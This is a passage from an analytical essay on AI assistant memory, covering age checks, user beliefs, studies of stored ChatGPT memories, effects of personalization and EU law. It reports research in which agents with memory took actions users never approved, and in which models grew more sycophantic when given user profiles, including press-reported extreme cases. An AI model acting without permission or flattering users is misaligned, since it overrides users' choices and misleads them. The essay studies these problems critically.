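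The memory rule comes closer to that standard. An auditor could tell a chatbot in one conversation that a dog has died, then open a second conversation and check whether the dog appears in the model's context. Dependency is harder to detect because it may develop over months through messages that each look harmless. A companion that cannot recall yesterday's quarrel or a favourite song has fewer ways to create dependency, so a memory limit achieves part of what the vaguer rule is meant to achieve, and an outsider can check it.

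The proposal would also bar social networks, video platforms and games from activating a built-in chatbot automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it.

### Proving one's age to be remembered

A provider can apply limits for minors to the right people only if it knows which users are minors. In New York, an operator may offer the restricted features only to users it has confirmed are adults, and it can take a user's word about their age only if they say they are a minor. An adult who does not complete the check therefore gets the version meant for minors.

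The rules meant to keep children's secrets out of storage thus require new information from everybody. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, the trade group's European arm, warned that age and identity data on this scale would attract criminals, as LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The head of the European Consumer Organisation also said that age verification raises serious privacy concerns. New York tries to limit the damage by requiring operators to delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and by banning its use for anything else. Operators must also offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them. The information's safety depends on operators actually deleting it, which users cannot see for themselves. Determined teenagers may get past the checks anyway, as Australia's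 online safety regulator found after the country restricted social media by age.

For adults, the limit works much like opt-in memory, except that an age check replaces the switch. But someone who verifies their age so that the assistant can remember an allergy also lifts the ban on flattery and the other bans on New York's list. Companies can also urge people to verify.

Critics also object to the state deciding for families. A bill in Congress called the CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for teenagers and let parents control how long a chatbot keeps a child's data, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to the bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A fixed ban on memory would leave parents even less to decide. Ambrose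 (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, would prefer parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. CCIA wanted New York's restrictions to end at age 13. A 17-year-old who manages diabetes and wants every meal plan to take it into account would have good reason to agree with these critics.

Parental controls, however, depend on parents knowing what their children are doing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but based on parents' answers the figure was 26 percent. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it. Parents who do not know that their child uses a chatbot will not adjust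 its memory, but a fixed limit still protects the child.

Lawmakers can defend fixed limits more easily for children, because adults already make many decisions for them. But age is a poor guide to how well someone understands an assistant. A 16-year-old who builds chatbots for fun would lose personal memory under New York's law, while the adult with the job offer could prove their age and restore the note about failure.

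## What users believe the assistant remembers

Age is a poor guide to how well someone understands an assistant, but researchers can ask people what they think it remembers and look at what it has stored. Both help show whether ordinary users know enough to choose their own settings. Controls and warnings depend on users knowing enough, while protective defaults and fixed limits are for people who don't.

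### Four ideas about memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews about ChatGPT's memory with 18 people in China aged 19 to 27, most of them students. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the model's context. The researchers sorted the participants' answers into four mental models, or ideas of how the memory works.

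Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". Others thought their chats became training data, which might expose them to other users. Others, often people with some technical background, thought the system picked out facts and kept them. One imagined it putting the points it needed in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Many participants said they did not know, including one whom Zhang and colleagues describe as an AI researcher.

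People who thought memory ended with the conversation opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that kept following a bad instruction. This often works, because the old conversation is no longer in the context. But if the person with the job offer opened a new chat to get a fresh opinion, the note about fear of failure could still be in the context. People who believe that closing a chat erases it may also confide more than they otherwise would. Someone who thinks of memory as training could turn off the training switch, believing that this stops the assistant from keeping notes.

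One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another knew how to delete a memory but doubted that the company would really remove it. Several protected themselves by leaving personal details out of their questions instead of using a setting.

Some of these beliefs used to be correct. ChatGPT carried nothing between chats until 2024, and three participants listed version 3.5, released before then, among the versions they used. Lin describes two opposite beliefs, that a model remembers nothing about the user and that it remembers everything. Each is partly right, because chatting doesn't change the model's weights but the product may store information separately.

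The interviews can't show how common each idea is. Zhang and colleagues note that their participants were better educated than average, so other users may well understand less. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed another 20 ChatGPT users about memory and privacy for *AI Never Forgets*. Xu and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which users were often surprised by what an assistant had kept.

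### What ChatGPT had written down

Under the older system, ChatGPT saved memories with a tool called "bio", and the history that users could download recorded each use. Dash and colleagues searched 80 donated histories for these records and traced each one back to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memories from 65 people, and the other 15 had none.

Users probably wanted some of the 96 percent of memories that followed no detected request. A user who writes "always answer me in Spanish" clearly wants ChatGPT to keep the instruction, but the message contains none of the researchers' trigger words.

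Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories by the definitions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It found personal data in 28 percent of the memories, and data of the kinds the law protects most strictly, such as health and religion, in 7 percent. The 28 percent figure is rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time in a sample of 100. It is also probably too low, because the law covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and nearly every memory relates to the account's owner.

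The shares are much higher when counted by person than by memory. Ninety-one percent of participants had at least one memory containing personal data, and 54 percent had at least one in a strictly protected category. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, makes a similar point about a larger collection of memories. Names appeared in 14.6 percent of them and family details in 3.7 percent. These shares look low for any one memory but add up across all of a user's memories.

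GPT-4o was more reliable when it labeled memories as psychological, agreeing with the human annotators 93 percent of the time. It gave about half of the memories this label, but most were less intimate than the label suggests. Nearly three quarters of them recorded something the user wanted, such as better self-regulation. Only 14 percent recorded an emotion, which is about 150 memories, or 7 percent of the total. Notes like the one about fear of failure are therefore unusual, but many people could have one, since those with any memories had more than 30 on average.

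On average, 84 percent of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Dash and colleagues describe this result as 84 percent of the memories being directly grounded in what users had said, but it measures only shared words. The history also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared each memory only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63 percent.

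A memory can also reuse the user's words and still be inaccurate. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what the user said. In a separate check, GPT-4o classified each memory by how well the user's history supported it. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. The last group comes to about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given.

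Dash and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so the participants were not typical users. Lighter users probably have fewer stored memories. People with the most to hide may also have declined to donate their chats, in which case the sample would underrepresent sensitive material.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and still found that 95.36 percent of the updates followed no explicit request. Because the result was so similar on other continents, the finding is unlikely to depend on typing errors or on the habits of American and European users. However, this search would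 probably also have missed requests such as "always answer me in Spanish".

Their figures for health are less certain. They report that 41 percent of the updates disclosed health information, which contradicts their giving 82 percent the lowest risk score, defined as containing no personal health data. Most of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. Symptoms and stigmatized conditions accounted for 260 updates, or just under 4 percent.

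Zaman and Hoque also describe cases where ChatGPT stored a passing complaint as a lasting trait. In one example, with details altered for privacy, it recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Someone who asks about a cough in January would not expect the assistant to assume in June that they still have it.

Neither team asked the people who donated their data what they thought ChatGPT had stored. The beliefs and the records come from different users, so a gap between what people believe and what ChatGPT stores is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Both sets of records also come from the older system, which saved memories as separate notes, so they leave out anything ChatGPT drew from past chats without saving a note.

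### Who knows about the settings

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users, "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" Their article, which is about how personalization changes replies, doesn't report the answers. The answers would be hard to interpret anyway, because the survey had already led people to the memory page and told them to make sure memory was on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could provide better evidence of whether users know about memory by publishing how many have ever opened or changed the memory settings.

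In an experiment described in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot that had ChatGPT's memory and training controls behind the profile icon. Nobody pointed out the controls, and none of the participants looked for them. When the researchers added a privacy panel that displayed both controls, eight people explored them and five used at least one.

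In the FENCE study, Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to deal with information they did not want an assistant to remember. With typical memory controls, only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. These were regular users who already had a reason to look, so people who have never thought about what an assistant remembers would probably do no better.

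ChatGPT will delete a saved memory on request, but users can't easily tell what the request has changed. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for it as a test. The participant said "I don't believe it" when the assistant replied that it didn't remember the number, which was still visible further up the chat.

### Removing one fact

Suppose the person with the job offer discovers the note about fear of failure and wants ChatGPT to forget the whole subject. They first mentioned the fear in a chat in March, and ChatGPT saved the note from that chat. They mentioned it again in a now-archived chat about a presentation. It also appears in a self-assessment in their ChatGPT file library and in an email to a friend, which ChatGPT can read because they connected Gmail.

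To follow OpenAI's help article, they would have to delete the saved memory, the March chat, the archived chat and the file, and remove the item from the memory summary. They would also have to delete the email or disconnect Gmail, which would end the assistant's access to all their other emails. If they had written about the fear in their custom instructions, they would need to edit those too. The changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

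Anyone who takes only one of these steps, or uses a shortcut, leaves something behind:

| What the user does | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the saved memory or asks ChatGPT to forget it | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Chats, files and emails that mention the fear |
| Deletes the March chat | The conversation is gone | The memory saved from it, and the other sources |
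| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fear less often | The original sources |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT can no longer read the inbox | Past chats that already used the email |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats is due for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary is gone and memory is off | Past chats |

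Someone who thinks memory belongs to a conversation would naturally delete the March chat and stop there, as two of Xu and colleagues' participants did. Even a careful user could miss a copy. If the fact is in five places and the user has an 80 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about one in three (0.8⁵).

The user also has no reliable way to check the result, because users cannot see everything the newer system holds (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*). *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, also concludes that they store more than users can see.

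Turning memory off is much easier than removing one fact, but the chats stay in the user's history. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including one about the fear of failure, even if the user never mentions it again.

Most people may only want the assistant to stop using a fact, not to remove it from everywhere. They can turn memory off or ask their question in an unpersonalized temporary chat. Turning memory off requires much less understanding than editing it, but users who do so also lose help they wanted, such as advice that fits the camera they own. They would have to edit the memory to delete the fear while keeping the camera.

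### Whether teaching would be enough

Some of these mistakes look easy to correct. People could learn from a single sentence that opening a new chat doesn't clear the assistant's notes. The panel that displayed ChatGPT's controls also helped, since eight out of ten people explored settings that none of them had looked for before. Xu and colleagues found that 12 of 15 participants understood FENCE's memory better than the usual kind, and the clearest improvement was in knowing why it had or had not saved something. In both experiments, though, people learned from a redesigned product, so the results support better design more than separate lessons.

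Users can learn from lessons how memory works in general, but not what the assistant has written about them in particular. Someone could explain perfectly how saved memories work and still not know that ChatGPT had recorded their fear of failure unless the product showed them the note. Zhang and colleagues found people who were unsure about memory at every level of technical background and experience, which also suggests that general knowledge is not enough.

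Some people don't want to learn how an assistant's memory works. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people about what conversational AI remembers. One participant thought that controls over what carries between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", and added, "the less I know, the better". The same person wanted to be able to make the assistant forget health symptoms and to see when a stored fact was shaping an answer. Another asked for "just one button to manage the memory per chat". Neither would need to know how the software retrieves a note to use these features, but a provider would have to be willing to build them.

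People can choose well for the wrong reasons. Someone might turn memory off because they think it trains the model, and be happier with it off. Others might pass a test on how memory works and never open the settings. So a knowledge test can't establish whether users are able to choose. It would be more useful to know whether they end up with the setting they would pick after seeing how memory changes the answers they get.

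### An experiment that could decide

A company could test how accurate these beliefs are by studying 2,000 people chosen at random from all users who have memory on. A sample of volunteers who already worry about memory would be misleading. At the start, each person would write down what they thought the assistant had stored and what deleting a chat would remove. With their permission, researchers would then compare these answers with what was actually stored. This would be the first time that users' beliefs and the stored records were measured in the same people.

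The researchers would then randomly divide the participants into four groups of 500. One group would take a short lesson on how the assistant's memory works. Another would get a redesigned assistant that identified a stored fact when it affected an answer and offered a second answer that didn't use it. The third would get both, and the fourth neither. After six weeks, the company would change how the assistant's memory worked, to see whether the benefits of the lesson lasted after an ordinary product update.

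After three months, everyone would see their own notes and several of their own questions answered with and without those notes, and would then choose a setting. The researchers would count how many people in each group already had the setting they chose. With 500 people in each group, a difference between 60 percent in one group and 70 percent in another would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

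If the lesson alone led most people to the setting they later chose, that would be good evidence for teaching. If it improved their knowledge but not their settings, more lessons would be unlikely to help, and users could not reasonably be expected to choose for themselves. If the redesigned assistant worked without a lesson, the provider could let people choose without teaching them first. In the invented thousand-user example, making everyone choose did better than the best opt-in result only when at least about 64 percent of people chose the setting that suited them, so that figure could serve as a rough pass mark. If every group stayed well below it, the case for a protective default or a fixed limit would be stronger.

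The final choice would be an imperfect measure of what is good for people. Someone might prefer the answer that used the note about fear of failure because it was gentler, even if its advice about the job was worse. The order of the two answers could also affect the choice, so the researchers would have to vary it.

Researchers outside the companies would struggle even with the first step. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, the history that ChatGPT users can download no longer includes their memories, so volunteers can't donate those memories.

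## What personalization does to the answers

People lose little by not knowing what an assistant has stored about them if those facts only improve its answers. They lose more if some facts make answers worse, especially when they can't tell which answers are affected. Researchers have measured both better and worse answers, though more often in simulations than in real use.

### What memory improves

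*MemoryBench* (2025), a set of tests for systems that learn from use, compared models with and without memory on the same tasks, using feedback on earlier attempts. The systems with memory mostly did better. The feedback came from simulated users, but a teacher who has corrected one lesson plan could reasonably hope for the same improvement in the next.

Developers also find that memory keeps people talking. *MMAG* (2025) reports that after developers added memory to Heero, an app for learners, user retention rose by 20 percent over four weeks and the average conversation lasted 30 percent longer. These figures measure engagement, which can rise for bad reasons as well as good ones. It can also fall when answers improve, because a learner who got the right explanation sooner would have a shorter conversation.

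Satisfaction is harder to improve. *MemUse* (2026) describes a deployment in which people rated 1,270 sessions with an assistant under seven memory conditions. Designs that recalled facts more accurately did not get higher ratings, and all of them were rated practically the same as one that relied on a summary alone. The comparison cannot show whether memory satisfies users more than no memory, but it suggests that the improvements in recall that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT may not make users any happier.

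A trial on stress came closer to measuring a benefit in people's lives. In *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations in both groups, and in one group it also received data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring that the person wore. On a 40-point scale, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other. Chance could explain the difference between the groups. The researchers also did not assign people at random, and the ring group started out more stressed, so its average had further to fall.

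The groups differed more in their opinions of the chatbot. In the ring group, 44.4 percent praised its tailored replies, compared with 14.3 percent in the other group. But both groups rated its recommendations about equally, and most people in each found the suggestions generic or repetitive. The extra data made the replies feel more personal without making the advice seem better, so a company that asked users only whether its assistant felt personal would have overestimated the benefit.

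### Fewer questions, more actions without permission

Some assistants also act for the user, for example by booking trips or replying to invitations. An assistant with memory should not ask again about things the user has already decided. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such assistants still ask, and whether they also act on things the user never decided.

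In one of the 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to accept every invitation from now on if the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept at once in the first version and ask the user in the second.

Chen and colleagues ran two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with and without memory. The table shows the percentage-point change in each error rate when the agents had memory.

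| Agent | Model | Needless requests for confirmation | Acting on offers the user had ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen | −24 | +14 |
| OpenJarvis | Qwen | −12 | +11 |
| Hermes | DeepSeek | −23 | +6 |
| OpenJarvis | DeepSeek | −6 | +4 |

In every case, memory reduced needless questions but increased actions without permission. Whether users benefit overall depends partly on how often they accept such offers. Chen and colleagues also examined 395 offers that assistants had made in real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7.3 percent of them and ignored 24.3 percent. At those rates, Hermes with Qwen would ask about 18 fewer needless questions and take about 34 more actions without permission per 1,000 offers. This estimate is rough because more than half of the real offers concerned only the current conversation. Users also went along with another 41.3 percent of the offers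 without saying yes, so it is hard to tell what they wanted.

Much of the problem began when the agents saved notes to memory. When they stored an offer that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. In a related test, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory system recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks.

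The conversations and actions in these tests were simulated. The error seems partly fixable without any effort from users. Chen and colleagues added a record of who had proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, along with a check before the agent acted. With one memory system and the Qwen model, actions without permission fell from 44 to 8 percent of the relevant cases.

### More agreement

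An assistant that only gives advice can still do harm through sycophancy, which means agreeing with people who are wrong. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who each brought about 90 of their ordinary questions to a research chatbot over two weeks.

The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that conversation. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong. The last two columns of the table show changes in percentage points.

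| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With the full conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreeableness more than the whole conversation it came from did. Some of that rise may come from the instruction to personalize that Jain and colleagues supplied with the profile. They could not test commercial assistants directly, and those may build and use profiles differently. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations with no personal details (Llama 4 Scout by 15 points).

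*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented people, each written to elicit agreement with a claim that the model should question. It compared profiles that matched the person asking with profiles that didn't, to separate the effect of facts about the person from the effect of extra text. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when the right person's profile came directly before the message. It hardly changed with somebody else's profile, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced it.

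All 14 models became more agreeable when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A provider can therefore reduce the problem through its choice of model and where it places the profile, neither of which a user can see.

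The effects of personalization also depend on the assistant's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with invented personas. Another model compared each personalized reply with one written without a persona, so a score of 50 percent would mean no difference. When people asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8 percent of pairs and more hedged in 70 percent. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8 percent, so the models usually challenged people more when they personalized their replies.

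In debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4 percent of pairs. A few demographic details were enough to produce this effect, while adding neutral text instead of a persona made no detectable difference in a check with one model.

The result for advice supports the hopeful version of the job-offer example, in which the assistant asks openly whether a fear of failure is weighing on the decision. However, Kelley and Riedl paired the personas with the questions at random, so when a model used a persona to challenge someone's account, it relied on traits unrelated to the person who wrote the question. The increase in challenges therefore doesn't show that the models challenged people about the right things.

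The person with the job offer might also argue with the advice, saying that they panicked in their last two new teams and would surely panic again. Kelley and Riedl tested this kind of pressure on one model over ten rounds. Giving the model the persona did not by itself make it abandon its position more often, but objections based on personal experience did. In a second set of conversations, similar objections made the model more likely to support what the person wanted at that moment over their long-term goal.

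Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame in conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. The difference may come from the profiles. Kelley and Riedl gave models random personas with no instructions, whereas Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, profiles that fitted the message had the largest effect. Perhaps a profile makes a model more agreeable about such conflicts mainly when it is relevant to the question or the model is told to use it. The studies also used different models and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

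### Facts that don't belong and options that go missing

Personalization can spoil an answer without flattering anyone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without user profiles and remembered conversations. The researchers drew some of the profiles from real Reddit posts and invented the rest, along with all of the conversations. They scored each model out of 100 on three measures, with higher scores meaning fewer problems. Averaged over the models, adding both kinds of personal information had these effects:

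| Measure | No personal information | Profile and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the person | 81 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 |

Irrelevant details include mentions of someone's job or health in an answer to a general factual question. Scores on this measure varied widely between models. With only a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

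For the second measure, the researchers pooled the options a model had suggested for 50 profiles and marked which ones would be useful to each person. They counted how many of those useful options a personalized reply included. The useful options that the models left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health.

This measure may undervalue a short, well-chosen list. The traveller in OpenAI's Singapore example wanted a few places that suited them, so four good suggestions may be better than twenty. The sycophancy score has a similar weakness, because it counts movement away from a general answer and towards the user's preferences, which is sometimes what the user wants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they measured may be welcome. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that profiles change answers a great deal than that profiles make answers much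 worse. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8 percent of the replies they tested moved to the opposite side.

Better recall may make these problems worse. In *OP-Bench* (2026), Hu, Long and colleagues tested six models for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and replies that kept returning to the same facts, using 1,700 questions based on the long dialogues of 20 speakers. Adding memory reduced the models' scores by 26 to 61 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, the two memory systems that did best on a separate test of recall scored lowest on this one.

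Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the software retrieving memories even when they had nothing to do with the question. The models then gave the remembered text more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. OpenAI's recall test would not measure how often an assistant uses facts it should have ignored.

### The reply nobody sees

Users can catch some of these errors. A remark about their divorce in an explanation of long division would look strange, and they would see birthday drinks they never agreed to in their calendar. But they can't tell from the reply alone that the assistant's agreement is unearned or that it left an option off a list. To detect either problem, they would have to compare the reply with the one they would have received without memory, which the assistant never wrote.

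People notice differences between personalized and unpersonalized answers when they see both. Jain and colleagues showed students pairs of short explanations of US political topics, one written with the student's conversation in the context and one without. In 48 percent of pairs, students gave the two explanations different ratings for how well each matched their own views. Random variation between replies probably accounts for some of these differences. In ordinary use, the students would have seen only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

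A button such as Gemini's "Try without personalization" supplies the second reply, but one comparison is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant recommends taking the job in 70 percent of replies without the note about fear of failure and in 40 percent of replies with it. The note then has a large effect. If the user generates one reply of each kind, the chance that the advice differs is:

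0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

However, two replies written without the note would also differ quite often:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The user can therefore learn little about the note's effect by comparing two answers, whether they differ or match. They would have to repeat the question many times with each setting, which few people would do over a job offer. The company can make this comparison across thousands of conversations.

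Some improvements to personalization could make its remaining problems harder to notice. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider whether the personal information was necessary before they answered. This removed most of the irrelevant details from Claude Haiku 4.5's replies and raised its score from 16 to 91. But GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 20 to 48, compared with almost 100 when it had no personal information. Users of an assistant with this fix would still get much of the undue agreement, but they would no longer see the out-of-place remarks that might have alerted them to its memory.

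User ratings are also a poor way to detect problems, because people may rate a flattering reply highly. Complaints to a company will therefore tend to be about errors users can see.

### From invented people to real ones

With invented personas, researchers can ask the same question, change one fact about the person and attribute any difference in the reply to that fact. They also avoid exposing anyone's private conversations. But the profiles in these tests are tidier than the notes an assistant keeps about a real user. Even the profiles that Wang and colleagues drew from real Reddit posts always covered ten attributes, including physical and mental health. Real notes might instead hold a camera model, an old address and a complaint about one bad week.

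Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote their messages to invite agreement, which makes the messages harder than most of what people ask. A request for a pasta recipe, for example, gives the assistant little to flatter. The researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often the problem occurs in deployed products. Their average rise of 7 percentage points would mean 70 more bad replies in 1,000 messages like these, not in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

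Real use could also be worse than the tests. Jain and colleagues had only two weeks of conversation from each student and expect models to mirror people more over a longer period. They also paired students' histories with other people's conflicts. A person's own history may bear much more directly on their own quarrel, and they can keep arguing from experiences the assistant cannot check.

A newer model is not a reliable safeguard either. GPT-5.1 showed no significant rise in sycophancy in Jain and colleagues' test, but the later GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 10 on Wang and colleagues' measure when it received a profile. The two tests use different definitions of the problem, so a model that passes one may still fail the other.

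Harm in actual use is harder to attribute to memory. Jain and colleagues cite press reports of two extreme cases. One ChatGPT user became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In the other case, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. A long conversation can go wrong like this without any memory of earlier ones, so these cases show how dangerous agreement can be, but not whether memory added to the danger.

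Kelley and Riedl cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies led people to see their own behaviour as more righteous and made them less willing to repair a conflict. If memory makes an assistant more sycophantic, memory could plausibly have the same effect on users. But Jain and colleagues did not track whether the replies changed what their students did, and Kelley and Riedl's users were simulated.

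A company could test the whole chain with users who agreed to take part. It would randomly leave personal notes out of some people's requests for advice, then ask everyone months later what they had decided and how it had turned out. For the job offer, it would ask whether the person took the job and whether they regretted their choice. The results would also replace the two invented numbers in the thousand-user example, which are how many people are harmed by memory and how badly.

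## Where EU law puts the burden

European lawmakers have had to write rules for AI assistants without knowing how many people an assistant's memory harms or how badly. Several EU laws apply to these assistants, and each makes the company responsible for some problems and leaves others to the user. No EU law in force sets a default specifically for an assistant's memory. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has proposed a memory rule in the KIDS Act, but only for minors. For adults, the division of responsibility depends on general rules about AI, online services, personal data and unfair business practices.

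The table sorts these rules by kind of protection. It lists off switches separately from defaults because a company that has to provide an off switch can still leave the feature on by default.

| Rule | What the company must do | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Make sure staff understand AI (2024 text) | Education | Applied from February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Avoid manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm | Limit | Applied from February 2025 |
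| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Warning | Start date August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Avoid manipulative interfaces | Limit | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Explain how recommendations work | Warning | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Protect minors, with guidelines on their settings | Default | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Offer recommendations without profiling | Off switch | In force |
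| GDPR, Article 25(2) | Use only necessary personal data by default | Default | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Avoid manipulative interfaces | Limit | Proposed |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Let users disable addictive features | Off switch | Proposed |

### What the AI Act requires of a chatbot

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the obligations on chatbots as minimal unless the chatbots are explicitly manipulative.

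Article 4 of the 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, which it calls AI literacy. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. Neither version makes OpenAI responsible for teaching its customers. Under the 2024 text, a hospital that gives its nurses an assistant has to consider what they know about it, but nobody has to do the same for a patient who uses ChatGPT at home.

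Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Commission's proposed amendments would have given companies more time to mark AI-generated content, but not to give this notice. A company can omit the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. An assistant could comply with Article 50 and still use a note about someone's fear of failure without telling them.

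Article 5 is stricter but much narrower. It bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If the person with the job offer turns it down because the note made the assistant's advice more timid, they may well have decided differently than they would have without the note. A lawyer could even argue that the note is subliminal because the user never sees it. But OpenAI did not set out to frighten anyone away from a job, and a regulator might not regard a missed pay rise as significant harm.

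The article also bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again only where significant harm is likely. Someone deep in debt might count as vulnerable, but someone merely nervous about their career probably would not. The Chartered Governance Institute suggests that the bans could cover certain addictive design features. Even so, they are for extreme cases, and an assistant that agrees with people slightly too often would remain legal.

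None of these articles sets a default for memory. A company can comply with all of them whether memory starts on or off.

### How far the Digital Services Act reaches ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly regulates services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Several of its rules on design apply to online platforms, which store content for users and make it available to the public. Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Article 27 requires them to explain in plain language how their recommender systems choose what to show each person. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, it must let users switch between them easily at any time.

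Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to protect their privacy, safety and security, with an exemption for small companies. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do this. As Galissaire describes, the guidelines recommend default settings that keep minors' accounts private and turn off features that can contribute to excessive use. So the Commission already accepts that a company should choose protective settings for people who may not choose them for themselves, at least when those people are children. The guidelines are not binding, but the KIDS Act would turn some of them into firm rules.

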